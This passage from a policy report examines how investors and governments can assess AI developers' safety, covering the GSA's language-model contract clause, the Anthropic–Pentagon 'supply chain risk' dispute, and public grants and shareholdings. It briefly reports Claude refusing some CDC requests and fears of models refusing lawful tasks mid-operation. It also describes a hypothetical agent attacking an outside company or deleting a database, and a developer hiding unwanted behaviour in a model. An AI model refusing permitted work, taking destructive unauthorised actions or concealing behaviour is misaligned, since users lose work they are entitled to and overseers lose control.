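Shareholders face the same obstacle at Anthropic, where the founders' 50.1% of the votes would defeat any proposal they opposed. The total vote can also understate a proposal's support among other shareholders. If 30% of all votes favoured a proposal and the founders voted against it, about 60% of the other shareholders' votes would have been in favour. For a funder, the second figure is the better measure of what other investors think.

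Before Anthropic's listing, professional research on the company focused on who would be in charge. PitchBook (2026), a company that sells data to investors, gave it 8.0 for governance and expected the registration statement to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5. The open questions included whether the Amodeis would have founder control and whether the trust would keep its status. The answers matter to a buyer who wants to know how much say shareholders will have, but they don't measure safety quality, since Alder and Birch would get the same answers if they had identical charters.

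## How governments have chosen among AI developers

Unlike most shareholders, governments can require a developer to pass a safety test before they buy from it, write inspection rights into the contract, and hold every supplier to the same terms. In 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, gave agencies new rights to test language models and suspend their use. By contrast, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shut out Anthropic that year because the company insisted on two limits on how the military could use its models.

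### How a public buyer chooses a supplier

Procedures vary between countries, but a large public purchase usually goes through five stages.

| Stage | What the buyer does | How safety can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Describes what it needs | Demand an outside test or a standard of security |
| Eligibility | Checks each bidder's finances, record and clearances | Exclude bidders with serious unexplained failures |
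| Evaluation | Compares bids on price and quality | Score safety, or set a minimum |
| Contract | Agrees terms with the winner | Add testing rights, notices and a right to suspend use |
| Monitoring | Checks performance and decides whether to renew | Test again whenever the model changes |

The buyer can screen out careless developers during the first three stages. The last two cover what a developer does once it has the contract.

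If safety is only one score among several, it may have little influence. In a hypothetical contest with 100 points, ten of them for safety, a developer called Alder gets all ten and its rival Birch gets two. But Birch has a cheaper and faster product, so it earns 82 of the other 90 points to Alder's 70 and wins by 84 to 80. With the other scores unchanged, safety would have to be worth more than 15 points for Alder to win. A minimum safety score of five would exclude Birch, but it would give Alder no reason to be safer than the minimum.

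Either method needs someone who can judge safety, and many agencies have no one who can. In 2024 Tom Zick and colleagues reported what officials in Brazil, Singapore and Canada had learned from using checklists and risk assessments to buy AI. They identified lack of expertise as one of the three main problems and warned that such procedures could become performative. An official can record that a developer tested its model without knowing whether the tests were any good.

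Large agencies can vet developers more thoroughly. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department and outside cloud companies also tested each new Claude model before approving it for operations. These checks are good evidence of how well Anthropic guards secrets and how its models perform on military tasks, but much weaker evidence of how the company handles models it uses only internally or how it decides when to release a model.

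### The GSA's clause for language models

Most agencies don't have the Pentagon's resources, so standard contract terms matter more to them. The GSA issued a clause for language models on 28 September 2026, effective 19 October. The clause is a "class deviation", so agencies can use it before the formal rulemaking that will follow.

Mondaq describes three versions of the clause. The March draft banned any AI component that a non-American entity made, developed or controlled. The GSA removed the ban from the June draft after heavy criticism from industry. That draft still required models to be neutral, nonpartisan tools free of "ideological dogmas", and it required contractors to report any incident affecting a company that handled government data. The final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective, and contractors must report only incidents that may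 affect government data.

It also covers fewer purchases, because it applies only when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. A contractor that uses a model for its own office work is generally exempt.

But the final clause gives the government more power to stop using a model. The June draft let it suspend use until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, while the final clause lets it suspend use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause also overrides a contractor's conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

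Its official title refers to "basic safeguarding of data", and that describes many of its duties. Some also give the buyer information about safety.

| Duty or right | What it can reveal about safety | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Automated government tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors | How the model behaves in those tests | Models the government isn't buying, and the developer's own conduct |
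| Notice within seven days of a material change that weakens safeguards or worsens performance | That the developer has loosened its safeguards | Changes the developer considers immaterial |
| Notice of security incidents within 72 hours, with daily updates | Failures that may affect government data | Failures that harm only other people |
| Means for human oversight, and a record of an agent's steps | What the system did, with a chance to intervene | The model's internal reasoning |
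| Separate storage, deletion and a ban on training with government data | Very little | Almost everything except data handling |

The seven-day notice is the most useful of these for detecting hidden action, but it might not reveal Alder's shortened tests, because Alder could shorten them without changing the model's safeguards. The incident notice would not cover an agent that attacked an outside company during the developer's internal tests if no model in government use was involved. The GSA narrowed that notice after June, sparing contractors some paperwork but giving up information about how carefully they work.

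Human oversight is more a safety measure than a source of evidence about the developer. MeriTalk reports that contractors must provide commercially reasonable means for officials to oversee the model's work and intervene in it. An official who stops an agent before it deletes a database prevents harm regardless of the developer's character.

The value of the testing right depends on the skill of the agency's testers. A small agency might never use it, or might ask a model a few questions and learn nothing about rare failures. Agencies could share the cost by having one expert team test each model for all of them. They would also need to share reports of violations, since under the clause these go to the contracting officer, who may be the only person outside the company to see them.

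The financial penalty is limited too. If the government ends an order because the contractor breached its terms, the contractor pays decommissioning costs of at most 25% of that order. On a $20 million order, that is at most $5 million, whereas Alder gained $200 million by shortening its tests in the earlier example. Losing future sales could deter contractors much more, but only if the government is ready to switch suppliers.

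Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed requiring safety reviews for federal contracts. Most of the GSA's duties begin after an agency has chosen a supplier, whereas a review could influence the choice. Developers usually sell much the same model to everyone, so fixing a fault found in a review would also benefit other customers and the public. The government can also enforce a contract condition by withholding payment, whereas the White House accord is voluntary.

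The value of a review would depend on who did it and what they could see. A reviewer that the developer chose and paid would have the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's pollution auditors. A $5 million review would add 2.5% to the cost of a $200 million contract but 50% to that of a $10 million one. This would favour large developers unless a central fund paid for reviews or agencies accepted each other's. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a narrower measure, a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

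### Anthropic's two refusals

The Pentagon dispute was about whether a supplier could set its own limits on how its models were used. American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The version of Anthropic's usage policy that applied to the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not see how the department used its models.

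In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that the writers of existing law had not anticipated.

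In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" term. On 24 February he met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats conflicted, because one treated Anthropic as dangerous to national security and the other as essential to it.

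Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws. At about the same time, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safety provisions were "safety theater".

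On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, signed the memo describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat. Negotiations had not quite ended, and on 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here".

### The government's reliability argument

The government is reasonably worried about reliability, because a commander who depends on a model needs to know that it will not refuse a lawful task during an operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas made a similar point in the later appeal, citing the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting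 down unexpectedly".

Some evidence supported this worry. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. If so, the arrangement could have been unworkable in combat. Amodei replied that the limits "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

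The claim that Anthropic might deliberately disable Claude during an operation was much weaker. Michael warned of this in a four-page memo, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The government then pointed instead to the risk that Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in a future model before delivering it, which testing each model reduces but cannot remove.

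The Pentagon faced the same problem as funders who try to judge safety, except that it feared hidden caution rather than hidden carelessness. The problem arises with any company that sells models whose workings the buyer cannot inspect. The government said that a lack of trust set Anthropic apart. Yet the company had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do.

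### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because disputes under each law go to a different court. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed the risk of financial harm to one company against interference with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts then reached opposite results.

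| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that conduct includes | Sabotage or other subversion | Sabotage or other manipulation |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because of the disagreement over contract terms |
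| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |

Judge Lin, in California, found that Anthropic's stubbornness over contract terms did not make it a potential saboteur, and that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but she rejected the attempt to make an example of Anthropic and to stop military contractors from dealing with it even on civilian work.

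In Washington, the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives were irrelevant under the broader law. The National Law Review warns that this reading could cover ordinary commercial practices. For example, a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying might count as a supply chain risk.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". Otherwise, she feared, the government could exclude any contractor for enforcing lawful limits in good faith. On 13 October, Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the court to reconsider. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company said the judges had turned a law aimed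 at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor.

On 18 November the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the full D.C. Circuit had still not decided whether to hear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects it to agree. Morse bases this forecast on a small sample, the three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

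For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. After the September ruling, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. On 20 November Michael again called the company a supply chain risk. He complained that it would not allow battlefield management or weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions sound much broader than the two Judge Lin described.

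### Whether refusing the contract was a costly signal

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, roughly what Anthropic earned each day in the first half of 2026. A funder could have learned very little from Anthropic's willingness to give it up. But Hegseth had explicitly made a much larger threat before Amodei refused. Anthropic later estimated that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. Anthropic had an interest in giving the court a high figure, but the danger to its sales was clearly real.

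A signal separates careful developers from careless ones only if sending it would hurt a careless developer more, so a large loss is not enough. Lost sales would hurt Alder and Birch equally. Alder's managers would have an extra reason to refuse because they would dislike seeing an unreliable model fire weapons. Birch's managers might also refuse if they expected enough good publicity or thought Hegseth was bluffing. Anthropic's valuation reportedly passed $900 billion after the exclusion, but its revenue was growing so quickly that this doesn't show whether the refusal helped or hurt.

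The refusal is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic will give up money to keep certain limits on use. The limit on autonomous weapons bears directly on safety, because the company gave unreliability as its reason, while the limit on surveillance has more to do with civil liberties. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in the same month, so a funder could not have assumed that a company that held firm on one promise would hold firm on the others.

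### What other suppliers learn from the penalty

Any buyer is free to prefer a supplier that sets no limits on use. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer accepted this in court, arguing that the government could simply not buy the model. But a penalty that reaches a company's other customers affects more than one sale.

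A supplier whose managers value a safety limit at $150 million would give up a $100 million contract to keep it. If the government also threatened $3 billion of the supplier's other business, with a 10% chance of following through, the expected loss from refusing would be $400 million, and the managers would drop the limit. The threat can therefore work even if the government seldom carries it out.

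Some careful developers might avoid government work. If half the bidders are careful and half of those withdraw, the careful share of bidders falls from a half to a third. The developers that stay may all accept "all lawful uses", and governments then couldn't use acceptance to judge how careful each one is. The June 2026 directive against AI companies that limit government use makes this more likely.

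The government may also hear fewer warnings. A supplier that says its model cannot safely control weapons gives the buyer useful information, even if the supplier is wrong. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and 38 employees of major AI companies said the measures could discourage professional debate about dangerous uses. Both groups supported Anthropic in the case, and nobody has measured whether suppliers have become quieter. But suppliers have a clear incentive to say less, and if they do, soldiers and civilians would face risks that a developer knew about.

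Defenders of the Pentagon can answer that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight wars. That is a strong argument for letting the government choose another supplier, but it doesn't require the government to punish a company that declines the work.

### Grants, public computers and state shareholdings

Governments also support AI developers without buying anything from them. Eligibility usually depends on location, size and purpose. Safety is more often a research topic than a condition on how applicants behave.

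The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource began as a pilot in 2024. It gives computing time and other resources to researchers and teachers at American institutions, and to some small companies that hold federal grants. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of its first themes, but winning computing time for a safety project doesn't show that researchers run their own laboratory carefully.

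Britain's AI Research Resource includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and serves mainly researchers and smaller companies. In 2025 the government's AI Security Institute helped launch the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control. Because the money goes directly to safety research, a funder need not worry that the recipient will spend it on a faster product.

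The European Union gives start-ups and smaller companies access to public supercomputers through its AI Factories. In 2024 four start-ups won a contest for €1 million and eight million hours of computing time. The organisers expected the winners to release their models openly for non-commercial use or publish their findings. Openness spreads the benefits of public money but does not ensure that a model is safe. If a model turned out to be dangerous, its developer could not recall copies that other people had already downloaded.

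These programmes are mostly too small to decide which company leads the field. That makes safety conditions less powerful but easier to try out. A public computing centre could require larger projects to test for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents, while exempting a student training a small model. The centre controls the computers, so it could stop a project that broke the rules.

Some governments have gone further and bought shares. In August 2025 the United States agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants that it had awarded but not yet paid. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Intel is not a leading AI developer, but the deal shows that a state can own a large stake without gaining much say in how the company is run. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, has invested in the AI developer Mistral,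 and Britain has promised up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that can back British companies. These investments are mainly meant to build national capability. Mistral's failing grade from the Future of Life Institute suggests that public ownership does not guarantee good safety practice, or at least disclosure of it.

### Buying, subsidising and owning

| Method | When the government has most influence | Risk of favouritism | Risk of lock-in |
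|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | Before it signs or renews a contract | Officials favour an ally or punish a critic | Staff and software come to depend on one model |
| Subsidising | Before each payment or block of computing time | Support goes to national champions | Officials keep paying to protect what they have already spent |
| Owning | While it negotiates the purchase | The state goes easy on a company whose profits it shares | Selling a large stake could damage the company |

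Buying is probably the best of the three for improving safety across several developers, because a government can set the same conditions for all of them and renew them with each contract. It has less influence over a developer with many other customers. Subsidies offer more influence over developers that are short of computing power, but helping just one can push its rivals to cut corners on safety. A government could reduce that danger by paying for safety research that every developer can use.

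Lock-in weakens all the rights in a contract. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude but did not announce that it had finished until eight months after the designation, by MeriTalk's count. The lawsuits may have caused some of the delay. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. An agency that finds a safety fault in a model could have the same difficulty removing it. The agency can protect itself by testing a second supplier in advance and building software that works with either model. If keeping the second supplier ready costs $5 million a year and a failed switch would cost $100 million, it is worth paying for if the yearly chance of needing to switch is above 5%.

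Favouritism is harder to prevent, because judgements about safety leave officials much discretion. Publishing the criteria helps, as does having different people negotiate and assess risk. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment before a designation under the first of the two laws. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Suppliers would have had more reason to believe an independent assessor's conclusion, even if it had been the same.

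A state that owns shares in a developer has the same conflict of interest as a foundation that does, because a safety rule can lower the value of the shares. The public might gain far more from the rule than the state lost, but the loss would appear in the government's accounts at once, while the benefit might be that a disaster didn't happen. A state could give its shares to a body with no role in regulation or procurement, but ministers would still know what the shares were worth.
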